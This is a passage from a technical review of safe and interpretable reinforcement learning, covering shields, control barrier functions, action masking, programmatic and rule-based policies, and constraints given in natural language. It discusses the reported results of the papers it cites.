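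In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues reduce the computation by analysing only the situations that the agent could reach soon. In a two-player version of Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second. In an earlier study of a similar setting, Nils Jansen and colleagues had needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance. However, the online shield cannot account for dangers beyond the steps it analyses.

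### Control barrier functions

A robot that can move at any speed in any direction has no list of actions to check. For such systems, engineers use *control barrier functions*, like those that kept the robots safe in the hot dog study. The user supplies a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The user also supplies a model of how actions change the state, and a number α between 0 and 1. Every action must then satisfy

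$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s),$$

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. The safety margin h may therefore shrink by at most the fraction α in one step. If the policy's action breaks this condition, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it:

$$\min_{a}\ \lVert a - a_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s).$$

Suppose a robot is at position x = 8 metres on a line, with a wall at 10 metres. The margin is the distance to the wall, h = 10 − x, which is now 2. With α = 0.5, the margin after the next step must be at least 1, so the robot may go no further than position 9. If the policy outputs a step of 3, which would take the robot through the wall, the filter reduces it to 1. The filter would not change a step of 0.8 or any step away from the wall.

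The next limits are 0.5 and 0.25, so the robot can keep approaching the wall but never reaches it. With α = 1, the filter would let the robot go right up to the wall in one step. With α = 0.1, the first limit would be only 0.2. The user therefore chooses both where the boundary is and how cautiously the robot approaches it.

In general, the margin after k steps is at least $(1-\alpha)^k$ times the starting margin, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. This guarantee holds only if h and the motion model are right. If the wall is at 9.4, the robot hits it on the second step, even though both steps satisfy the condition. The user must also choose h so that every safe state has at least one action that meets the condition. For a heavy robot that brakes slowly, h has to account for speed as well as distance.

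### Where a filter can intervene

*Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) compares three places for a filter. The filter can mask actions before the agent chooses, replace the chosen action afterwards, or change what the agent observes. Spieker tested all three in a card game and in a grid world, with ten training runs each, and agents with any of the three filters achieved higher rewards than an agent without constraints.

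In the card game, the agent had to place cards on four piles in rising or falling order. Masking actions worked best because it could rule out a card for one pile and allow it for another. Changing the observation could only hide cards that fitted on no pile.

In the grid world, the agent had to collect 16 different items, and picking up a duplicate ended the episode. Changing the observation worked best here in the end. The filter made duplicates look like walls, so the agent could plan a route around them from a distance. But an observer would not see those walls, and a record of the agent's actions would contain no correction to explain the detour.

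### What an override log contains

When a filter replaces actions, a program can record each override together with the rule behind it. For the robot near the wall, a log of four steps might look like this:

| Step | Position | Requested move | Actual move | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Wall rule: at most 1 towards the wall |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | Wall rule: at most 0.5 towards the wall |
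| 3 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| 4 | 9.7 | −1 | −1 | none |

The entries for steps 1 and 2 explain the corrections accurately because they record the calculation that caused them. An after-the-fact explanation of a neural network is not guaranteed to be accurate. For a shield, a useful entry would also include the predicted violation. "Valve must stay closed: level below 100 litres" is puzzling when the tank holds 94 litres, unless the entry adds that the valve, once opened, would have to stay open for three seconds.

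The log does not show why the policy output a step of 3 towards a wall. The robot may have been heading for a desk on the other side, or the policy may have misread the camera image. It also does not show why the robot moved so little at step 3 or turned back at step 4, because the filter allowed both actions. If a filter rarely intervenes, its log leaves most of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

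Counting overrides can also help show whether the filter or the learned policy is controlling the system. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that control a physical system and also choose how long to wait between commands. In a pendulum test with a fixed waiting time, the filter overrode the agent on 80.6% of steps, and the system in effect behaved like a standard textbook controller, although someone who saw only the steady pendulum could easily have credited the learned policy.

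A mask leaves a poorer record than a filter does, because the agent never requests a forbidden action. An engineer could look up the score the network gave the action before masking. But Huang and Ontañón show that training doesn't directly adjust masked scores, so a high score doesn't mean the agent has learned to prefer the action.

The filter's calculations can also help people before a decision. Könighofer and colleagues colour the corridors at each junction of their Snake game green, yellow, orange or red, according to the risk of a collision. A player can see which choices are dangerous, though not which safe corridor the agent will take. Their experiments measured how well the agents played and not what players learned from the colours. (A later section covers studies that test explanations on people.)

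### Why an agent may never learn the rule

An agent trained with a filter does not experience the consequences of breaking the rule. Training with a mask does not teach the network to distinguish states where an action is allowed from states where it is forbidden. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the effect by removing the masks after training. In Craftax, the average return of their strongest type of agent fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón found a smaller drop in their strategy game, from 40 to between 17 and 34, depending on map size.

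Zabounidis and colleagues solve this by training the network to predict which actions are allowed, while the true mask still controls its choices. When they replaced the true masks with these predictions, the agent kept a return of 43.2. They point out that engineers can inspect the predictions and correct mistakes. Unlike a mask alone, the predictions give evidence of whether the network can recognise when the rule applies.

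A shield that replaces actions causes a different problem. If the robot asks for a step of 3 but moves 1 and receives the reward for moving 1, asking for 3 seems as good as asking for 1. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions" and that the shield must stay on after training. They also consider penalizing each unsafe request, but this does not guarantee that the final policy avoids such requests.

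Könighofer and colleagues tested such penalties in Snake. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each trained agent won with and without a shield. The strict shield blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of a collision, and the lenient one used a threshold of 50%. All results in the last column used the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
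| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield on, but when it was off, the agent that had trained without it was clearly the best. The penalties helped the other agents somewhat, but not enough for them to catch up. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that penalizing a move that might lead to a collision later may teach the agent less than the collision itself.

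### Why a filter added later can make an agent over-cautious

Adding the filter only after training avoids this dependence, but the policy may then rely on actions that the filter does not allow. For example, it may have learned to cover the last 2 metres to a desk at the wall in one step. With the barrier from the worked example, the robot instead moves 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 metres, and is still short of the desk after four steps. The policy has not learned to account for this because nothing slowed the robot near walls during training.

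*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier reports that policies unaware of a filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) write that separating the controller from the filter often degrades performance, and they recommend training with the filter so that the controller can learn to account for it. The 2025 paper supports this recommendation by proving that a filter need not prevent an agent from learning the best policy within the constraint.

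Adding a filter after training sometimes helps. The Snake agent that trained without a shield won 870 games without one and 913 once it was added. That shield let the agent choose among the remaining safe corridors, whereas a barrier near a wall can slow every approach to a goal.

### CBF-RL

A filter that runs during training and then comes off would avoid both dependence and surprise, if the agent could learn the rule from it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, try to achieve this by combining a control barrier filter with a penalty. During training, the filter corrects the policy's unsafe requests, and the reward includes

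$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(m, 0) + \left(e^{-\lVert v_{\text{policy}} - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1\right).$$

Here m is the margin by which the requested velocity satisfies the barrier condition, and it is negative if the request breaks the condition. The second term becomes more negative as the filter's correction grows, but it never falls below −1, and σ sets how quickly it falls. In the wall example, the request exceeds the limit by 2, so the first term is −2. The second term is very close to −1 when σ is 0.5, the value used in the paper's navigation task. The agent is therefore safe during training but is still penalized for unsafe requests.

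They compared four ways of training a simulated agent to reach a goal among obstacles, and tested each in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was off, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent trained with neither device. It had become dependent on the filter, a risk that *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes for agents trained with such protection.

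Most of the success came from the penalty, which achieved 91.9% without the filter. Adding the filter raised this only to 92.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's motion, with 91.7% success with the filter and 87.6% without it. The filter helped mainly during training, when it prevented violations and helped the agent learn faster.

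They then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. In one test, the robot received commands to walk into obstacles and adjusted its speed to avoid them. In another, it climbed stairs without seeing them, relying on its sense of its joints and movement. The barrier for this task was the distance between the moving foot and the vertical face of the next step. The robot climbed steps 30 cm high, but with a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. It also climbed lower concrete stairs outdoors. These tests show that the method can work on a real robot, but its reliability is unclear because Yang and colleagues do not report how many attempts the robot made.

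### What removing the filter changes

Yang and colleagues remove the filter because a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy sensors, but the guarantee depends on the filter. Their theorem covers a simplified robot that moves at exactly the velocity the filter sets, and it still allows a small error that disappears only as the time steps become very short. Without the filter, the network's actions can violate the barrier condition, so the constraint is only a soft one. In the navigation test, failures rose from 10 to 73 in 1,000 layouts. To regain a guarantee, engineers would have to verify the network itself, as Corsi and colleagues did for the Turtlebot.

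During training, the program stores where each requested action would have taken the robot and where the corrected action took it, which is enough to reconstruct every override. This record ends when the filter is removed, so if the finished robot slows down near an obstacle, nobody can tell from a log whether the barrier rule was the reason.

An engineer could keep part of the log by still calculating the barrier condition without acting on it. The program would record every request that breaks the condition, but the robot would already be carrying out that request. The calculation would also need accurate estimates of the robot's position, and the filter was removed partly because those are difficult to get.

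## Policies restricted to a readable form

A user can constrain the form of an agent's policy instead of constraining what the agent does. Rudin and colleagues count finding constraints of this kind that make a policy both accurate and interpretable among the main open problems of interpretable reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried approaches ranging from making only the constraints readable to replacing the whole network.

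### Constrained normalizing flow policies

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, keep the network but pass its output through a chain of formulas, one for each constraint. A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions that turns a simple probability distribution into a more complicated one. At each step, the agent does the following:

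1. The network reads the state and produces a bell curve over actions. The program draws an action a from it, which can be any number.
2. The formula for the least important constraint squeezes a into the range that this constraint allows in the current state.
3. The formula for the next constraint squeezes the result into its own range, and so on. The most important constraint comes last.
4. The agent carries out the final action.

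For an action that is a single number, with an allowed range from l to u, a suitable formula is

$$a' = f(a) = \frac{l+u}{2} + \frac{u-l}{2}\tanh(a).$$

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so a′ always lies between l and u. Rietz and colleagues built similar functions for boxes, spheres and ellipsoids.

Their training algorithm, soft actor-critic, encourages some randomness and therefore needs to know how probable the final action was. Squeezing the actions into a smaller range packs them more densely, and the correction for this is

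$$\pi(a' \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\left|\frac{df}{da}\right|^{-1}.$$

For example, if the allowed range is half as wide, the density doubles. For actions with several components, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces the derivative.

Each formula is invertible, so different network outputs always lead to different actions, unlike with a filter that replaces actions. An engineer can also calculate the network's output from the action.

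Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor, where negative numbers mean moves to the left. Its battery is low and the charging station is on the left, so the battery rule allows only moves between −2 and 0. The network's output is 1, a move to the right. The table follows this output through the chain in two situations:

| Stage | Open corridor | Shelf half a metre to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | 1 | 1 |
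| After the battery formula | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Range allowed by the collision rule | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| After the collision formula | −0.23 | 0.07 |

The chain shows that the battery rule turns the robot round in the open corridor. Beside the shelf, the robot moves slightly to the right and breaks the battery rule, although any move between −0.5 and 0 would have satisfied both rules. The collision formula causes this by pulling small moves towards 0.25, the middle of its range.

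Rietz and colleagues write that the final actions lie in the overlap of all the allowed regions, but with formulas like this one, only the last constraint in the chain is certain to hold. They do rely on the order when constraints are incompatible, so that the most important one always takes precedence. The example also supports one of their arguments for the method, that looking at each stage can reveal a badly designed formula.

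They tested the method on a simulated point that had to reach a series of targets without hitting the walls or a central obstacle, or letting its battery fall below 20%. The battery lost 1% per step, and each side of the area had a charging station. They compared four agents: one with the flow, one without constraints, one with a penalty of 100 for each violation, and one trained by the Lagrangian method.

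The flow agent learned the task within a few episodes, as fast as the unconstrained agent, and almost never broke the rules during training. The Lagrangian agent broke the rules often at first and approached the best return only at the end. The penalty agent learned to avoid breaking the rules but never did the task well. These results come from three runs, which the paper presents as learning curves without a table of scores.

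The comparison favours the flow agent because its designers gave it knowledge that the others had to discover. The written battery constraint forbids only moves that take the charge below 20%, so a robot at 20% that is far from a station has no permitted move left. To avoid this, Rietz and colleagues in effect wrote the recharging behaviour by hand. They designed the battery formula so that its allowed circle shrinks and shifts towards the nearest station as the charge falls, which brings the agent there in time.

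The method needs this kind of help because it handles only constraints on single steps, not budgets for a whole episode. The designer must also be able to write down the allowed region for every state, and each region must be convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) removes the need for a handwritten formula by learning the transformation from examples of allowed actions. But the learned transformation is a neural network, so its steps no longer correspond to rules a person can inspect.

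Even with handwritten formulas, the chain has the same gap as a filter's override log. The robot's engineer can see why a move of 1 became −0.23, but not why the network first output a move to the right.

### Programs that imitate a neural network

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) replace the neural network with a program. The user supplies a template, called a sketch, that defines which programs are allowed, and software searches for the one with the highest return.

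For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed if-then-else statements that switch between PID controllers, the same kind of controller that Stooke and colleagues used to adjust Lagrange multipliers. Software had to find the conditions and the numbers. Trying programs at random and scoring their laps works badly, because a small change to a program can change its return unpredictably. The method, neurally directed program search, therefore uses a neural network as a teacher:

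1. Train a neural network to drive by ordinary deep reinforcement learning.
2. Record what the network observes and does during a lap.
3. List short programs that fit the sketch, and adjust the numbers in each so that its actions match the network's as closely as possible.
4. Let the best program drive. Record the situations it gets into, including ones the network would never have reached, and add the network's action for each to the data.
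5. Search for a better match among similar programs, and repeat until the return stops rising.

If two programs had lap times within a second of each other, the search kept the one with fewer if statements. One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator. In plain pseudocode, it reads:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
otherwise:                                      target = 0.40
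acceleration =  3.97 × (target − engine speed)
             +  0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps to the target)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
```

The program uses two of the 29 available sensors. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40, the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.16, when the car is exactly in the centre of the track, and 0 anywhere else.

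The table gives average lap times in seconds for the program, the network it imitated, and simplified versions of the search:

| Policy | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54.27 | 109.66 |
| Program, full method | 61.56 | 158.87 |
| Program without if statements | 61.60 | 165.13 |
| Program found without the network | 127.09 | none within 12 hours |
| Program found without the sketch | none within 12 hours | none within 12 hours |

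The readable form made the car 13% slower on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, but the program steered more smoothly and handled faults better. When the two sensors it relies on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network. It also completed laps on four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on all of them. Verma and colleagues could also prove bounds on how suddenly the program changes the acceleration, which they could not do for their large network.

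### Alternating between networks and programs

A program that imitates a finished network also copies its failures. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) treat the program form as an explicit constraint on the policy and reimpose it repeatedly during training. Their method, PROPEL, starts with a simple handwritten controller. It trains a small neural correction on top of the current program, searches for a new program that imitates the two together, then discards the correction and repeats the process. The correction provides a direction for improvement, and each search returns the policy to a readable form.

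Each method had 25 runs per track. The table shows the median lap time in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. A dash means more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Neural network | 2018 method | PROPEL, program | PROPEL, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
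| Ruudskogen | – (68%) | – (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | – (92%) | – (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

PROPEL's programs were faster than the earlier ones and much more reliable than the network. Part of the reliability comes from the handwritten controller PROPEL started from, which was very slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a trained network instead, it failed on several tracks. They also tried each policy on the four tracks it had not trained on. PROPEL's programs usually finished in ten of the 20 combinations, and the network in two.

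These results suggested that programs adapt better to new situations because of their form. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded on new tracks because they drove more slowly. They retrained the neural driver with half the usual weight on forward speed. Thirteen of 30 networks learned the easier track, and about 70% of those could then drive two new tracks. Four of 15 networks learned the harder track, and all four could drive two new ones. On one of those new tracks, the four networks averaged 166 seconds per lap, compared with 199 for the 2018 program.

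More than half of the cautious networks never learned their own training track, so the programs may still be more dependable. But the experiment shows that a network can transfer to new tracks without a readable form. In a grid-world benchmark, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a network the same view as a program, limited to the neighbouring cells, along with the network's own last action. After training on small grids, it solved four of the five tasks perfectly on grids of 100 by 100 cells, where earlier networks had mostly failed. Some of a short program's advantage evidently comes from ignoring most of its inputs.

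### Rules that add up to a value

A program can also make the agent's estimates readable instead of its actions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, estimate the return of each action a in state s as a sum of if-then rules:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_{a,i}\,\phi_{a,i}(s).$$

Here $\phi_{a,i}(s)$ is 1 if the conditions of rule $i$ hold in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_{a,i}$ is the number of points the rule adds or subtracts when it applies. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

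The agent learns from stored experience, as in ordinary Q-learning. For each stored step, the program calculates a target equal to the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then fits the rules to these targets. To improve a set of rules, it removes the one with the smallest weight, adds the rule that best reduces the remaining error, and recalculates all the weights. The method uses no neural network.

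The table compares average scores over ten runs, with ten rules per action. The deep Q-network (DQN) and PPO use neural networks, and the last column gives scores for a lookup table with one entry per state and action. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Rules | DQN | PPO | Plain table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.7 | −147.5 | −150.4 | −149.0 |
| Cliff walking | −13.0 | −13.0 | −101.3 | −13.0 |
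| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.464 |
| Postman, 4×4 grid | 34.3 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 34.8 |
| Postman, 5×5 grid | 32.5 | 33.8 | −58.1 | 35.8 |
| Postman, 7×7 grid | 28.6 | 27.3 | −91.6 | 28.2 |
| Taxi | −21.5 | 3.3 | −64.1 | 10.6 |

The rules had the best average only on the largest Postman grid, by a margin well within the variation between runs, although Yang and colleagues write that the rules outperformed the benchmarks in several environments. Elsewhere the rules mostly matched the best method, except in Taxi, where they did much worse than DQN and the plain table. Yang and colleagues attribute the Taxi result to the fixed number of rules. All seven tasks are small enough for a plain table to do well, so the results do not show how well the method would work with camera images as input. Using more rules did not always help. In Mountain Car, ten rules per action gave the best return,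 and 50 gave the highest success rate.

Blackjack shows how the rules work. Suppose the player holds 20 without an ace that can count as 11, and the dealer shows a 9. Among the rules that apply are these:

| Action | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stick | player has at least 20 | +0.349 |
| Stick | dealer shows at least 9, player has 8 to 20 | −0.538 |
| Hit | no usable ace, player has at least 17 | −0.769 |

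On these three rules, sticking has a value of −0.189 and hitting −0.769, so the agent sticks, as any experienced player would. Each rule is easy to read, but even the method's designers, Yang and colleagues, can misread what one contributes. They explain the −0.538 rule on its own, as encouragement to avoid sticking. However, the rule applies to almost every hand and mainly reflects the disadvantage of facing a strong dealer card. Whether the player should stick depends on how the total for sticking compares with the total for hitting. Yang and colleagues also give another rule's weight as +1.107 in their discussion, but it is 0.107 in the printed list of rules.

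### Accuracy and readability

Rudin and colleagues suggest that the 2018 programs drove slower laps than the network either because imitation lost something or because no short program drives as well. PROPEL's results support the first explanation, at least in part. A better search, using a simplified version of the same language, cut the median lap on G-Track from 108 seconds to 94. The network took 79 seconds, and the language might explain the remaining gap, which decision trees closed on that track.

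The three approaches also differ in how much of the behaviour they make readable. The flow agent lost no measurable performance, but only its constraints are readable, and the network still makes the decisions within them. Programs and rule ensembles make every decision traceable, and their performance depends on whether the task suits the form. (A later section covers the cost of constraints on behaviour.)

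*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* found no form that suits every task. The study trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks, rewrote them as plain Python, and measured their size and the time they took to compute an action. The best balance of simplicity and return came from decision trees in the video game Pong and from small neural networks in a lunar landing task. In the game Seaquest, which had 180 inputs, none of the small policies reached the required score. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be.

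### From short and symbolic to understood

None of the papers on flows, programs or rule ensembles above tested whether people understood the policies. Verma and colleagues write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and call their programs human-readable by construction. Their accelerator program shows that this is not enough. On the easier track, programs without any if statement were only 0.04 seconds slower per lap, although a reader would probably take the if statement to be the program's main decision. The term with the weight of 48.79 has more influence, since a rise of 0.01 in engine speed lowers the acceleration by 0.49, three times the 0.16 calculated earlier.

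Later programs can be even harder to read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, gives an example condition that adds and subtracts five quantities with abbreviated names and weights such as 0.79 and −1.84. It calls such programs more interpretable than neural policies, offers an optional language model to explain them, and leaves studies with people to future work. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) suggests that such studies are rare because participants would have to understand both the task and computer programming. It proposes using a score from a language model instead.

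Some researchers have tested related forms, mostly decision trees, on people. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019), 20 university students worked out the decisions of tree policies faster and more accurately than those of neural networks. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports similar results for trees and for paragraphs that describe them. Both studies support the claim that people can trace a tree more easily than a network, but a network is an easy baseline to beat, since few people would expect to calculate its output by hand.

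*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) instead compared readable forms with each other. The 231 participants, recruited online, watched a video of a simulated car on a highway. They predicted the car's next actions in four short clips, first without and then with an explanation of its policy. Each participant received the explanation in one of four forms: a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, a text, or a text with simpler wording and indentation.

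Overall, people with the tree answered more questions correctly than people with either text, although people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree. Participants with little computing experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. People rated the program the hardest to use, and one called it "functionally useless" for the task. The program and the tree expressed the same logic, so being short and symbolic did not determine how well a particular person could use them. A plain description might work better for the building manager than the program that the engineer prefers.

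People can also trace a policy's decisions without understanding what they are based on. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) turn video game agents into decision trees and ask people to work out the next action from the tree. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree branches on their values. Somebody can follow every branch correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing whether the third one measures the distance to a ghost or the position of a piece of fruit.

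## Constraints given as sentences, examples and preferences

The building manager may be unable to write a program or a formula, but can still tell the robot in English to keep out of the staff area, steer it along the right route, or watch two trips and say which was better. Researchers have developed methods for all three. Each requires software to turn what the person provides into something that training can use or a filter can enforce, usually a cost function.

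### HazardWorld

HazardWorld is a set of simulated tasks in which every episode comes with a constraint written in English. Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2020, in the paper that recommended everyday language for owners of household robots. It has three kinds of constraint:

- *Budgetary* constraints limit how often the agent may enter certain places, as in "You can get in lava, but only once."
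- *Relational* constraints set a minimum distance, as in "Always stay 1 step away from lava."
- *Sequential* constraints forbid something after an earlier event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

Online workers wrote the sentences. Each worker saw a scenario, such as lava that could be visited at most five times, and wrote what they would tell a friend who had to cross the map. After a student removed invalid texts, 984 remained for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot.

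The agent consists of two neural networks. The *constraint interpreter* takes as input the sentence and the agent's view, a seven-by-seven grid of cells. It outputs the number of visits allowed and a map that marks each forbidden cell with a 1. For sequential constraints it also tracks where the agent has been, so water cells can change from 0 to 1 once the agent has stepped on grass. The *policy network* then chooses an action from the view, the map, the number and a running count of how far the agent is over or under its allowance.

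Yang and colleagues first trained the interpreter to reproduce the correct maps and limits, using examples collected by an agent that moved at random. They then froze the interpreter and trained the policy on the costs it predicted, using a method related to constrained policy optimisation. When they trained both networks at once, the policy could adapt to maps that were still wrong.

The test used new sentences and a new task. A key that had earned the agent 3 points in training now lost it 3 points, and the agent could practise but received no true costs. Compared with alternatives such as a single network that took in the text and the view together, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward and cut violations by a factor of up to 1.8. It also handled several sentences at once, despite training on one at a time, because the program could add their maps together. Yang and colleagues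 report no variation between training runs, and they consider the benchmark far from solved.

The correct maps came from cost functions a programmer had written beforehand, so a user's sentence can only select a rule of a kind the programmer foresaw.

### The sentence and its interpretation

Software applies a program or formula to the agent as the user wrote it, but a learned interpreter must first translate a sentence, and the agent follows that translation. Rereading the sentence won't reveal a translation error, and neither will checking the agent against the interpreter's output. For example, if the interpreter marks the wrong cells on a map as forbidden, an agent that avoids every marked cell still passes the check.

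Constraints written in English can also be ambiguous. One worker wrote that grass has an explosion radius of three, so the friend should stay at least that far away. This leaves it unclear whether standing exactly three steps away is safe. In HazardWorld, the worker's scenario determines the correct answer, rather than the wording. A household robot has no such scenario to consult, and only its owner knows which meaning was intended.

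It therefore matters whether a person can inspect the interpretation. HazardWorld's maps would allow this. If the manager says "keep two steps away from the desks" and the map marks only the desks, anyone who sees the map can spot the error. Yang and colleagues use the maps to calculate costs in training and as an input to the policy, but do not report showing them to users.

### Costs inferred by a language model

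Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, replace the programmer's cost function with a comparison of texts:

1. The language model GPT-3.5 condenses the user's sentence to what it prohibits.
2. A smaller language model turns the condensed sentence into a list of numbers, $h_c$, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
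3. At each step, a program describes the agent's situation in words, using prepared templates, and the smaller model turns the description into an embedding $h_o$.
4. The program compares the two embeddings. The step has a cost of 1 if

$$\frac{h_c \cdot h_o}{\lVert h_c \rVert\,\lVert h_o \rVert} > T$$

and 0 otherwise, where T is a threshold that the engineer sets.

PPO-Lagrangian then trains the agent on these costs. In a grid world with scattered lava, water and grass, the comparison detected 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. On a map with a single safe path through lava, condensing the sentence reduced violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether a violation had occurred worked worst. GPT-4 did better, but not as well as the comparison. Both models are several generations old, so that ranking may no longer hold.

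In some tasks, the agents broke the rules less often than agents trained on true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the comparison counts risky but permitted moves as violations, which makes the agent more cautious. This may be good for safety, but it makes the sentence a poorer guide to the agent's behaviour, because the rule doesn't explain why the robot avoids a permitted place.

The method still needs an engineer to write the templates, and it can't detect an event that no template describes. The comparison also covers only one moment at a time. It can match a rule about lava to a description of the agent on lava, but it has no obvious way to handle "up to five times" or "after walking on grass". All the constraints in these experiments required the agent to avoid one type of terrain or object.

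### Filters that accept instructions

A sentence can also configure a filter while the robot is running. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, use the language model GPT-4o to translate each instruction into five fields: the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep, the maximum speed and the maximum turning speed. A camera system locates the object. The filter simulates possible movements a short time ahead and overrides commands that would break the limits.

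People can read the form, which is especially useful when the instruction is vague. In one of the paper's examples, a nurse asks a delivery robot to "be quiet around the patient's bed". The form has no field for noise, so the language model has to express quietness as a distance or a speed. Only the nurse can judge whether a slow robot is quiet enough, and a nurse who sees only the original sentence is unlikely to consider that question.

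Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked the user for clarification the other eight times, as it was prompted to do when an instruction was ambiguous. It never produced a wrong form without asking, which is encouraging because such an error may go unnoticed, while answering a question takes the user a few seconds. But 12 instructions are a small sample, and no users judged whether the forms matched what they meant.

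They also tested the whole system in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs per instruction. The last column shows how often a robot with an ordinary collision filter happened to obey.

| Kind of instruction | Obeyed | Obeyed and reached the goal | Obeyed with collision filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not go beneath an object | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Keep a distance | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Move slowly near an object | 93% | 90% | 17% |
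| Two instructions combined | 93% | 73% | 33% |
| Vague warning | 100% | 60% | 0% |

One vague warning was "Fruits can fall from the trees", and the system had to work out from this where not to go. Most failures to reach the goal were timeouts, which happened because the camera system marked too large an area as forbidden or the filter kept overriding the robot. A real TurtleBot 2 also obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk in a cluttered office. In all these tests the filter corrected a conventional route planner, so they do not show how it would work with a learned policy. The filter offers no formal guarantee because it samples only some of the possible movements.

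Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, do not use a readable form. Their filter is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It uses camera images, the robot's position and the sentence stating the constraint to estimate the worst safety margin that will follow a proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the proposed action. One network can serve many constraints, whereas earlier filters needed a new design or new training for each.

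In simulation, a robot arm had to move a block without touching one or two named objects. The filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the share in which the arm delivered the block fell from 100% to 40%. To check that the filter did not block contact with every object, Tabbara and colleagues put two objects in each scene, named one in the constraint, and steered the arm towards each in turn. An ideal filter would always prevent contact with the named object and always allow contact with the other.

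| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping a table, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping a table, new objects | 56% | 70% |

The filter clearly distinguished between familiar objects, but most of the difference disappeared with new objects in the block task. Results were better when the arm had to stack coloured blocks in a stated order. With three blocks, the arm picked them up in the right order in 80% of trials with familiar colours and 82% with new ones. With four blocks, it did so in 64% of trials with familiar colours and 44% with new ones.

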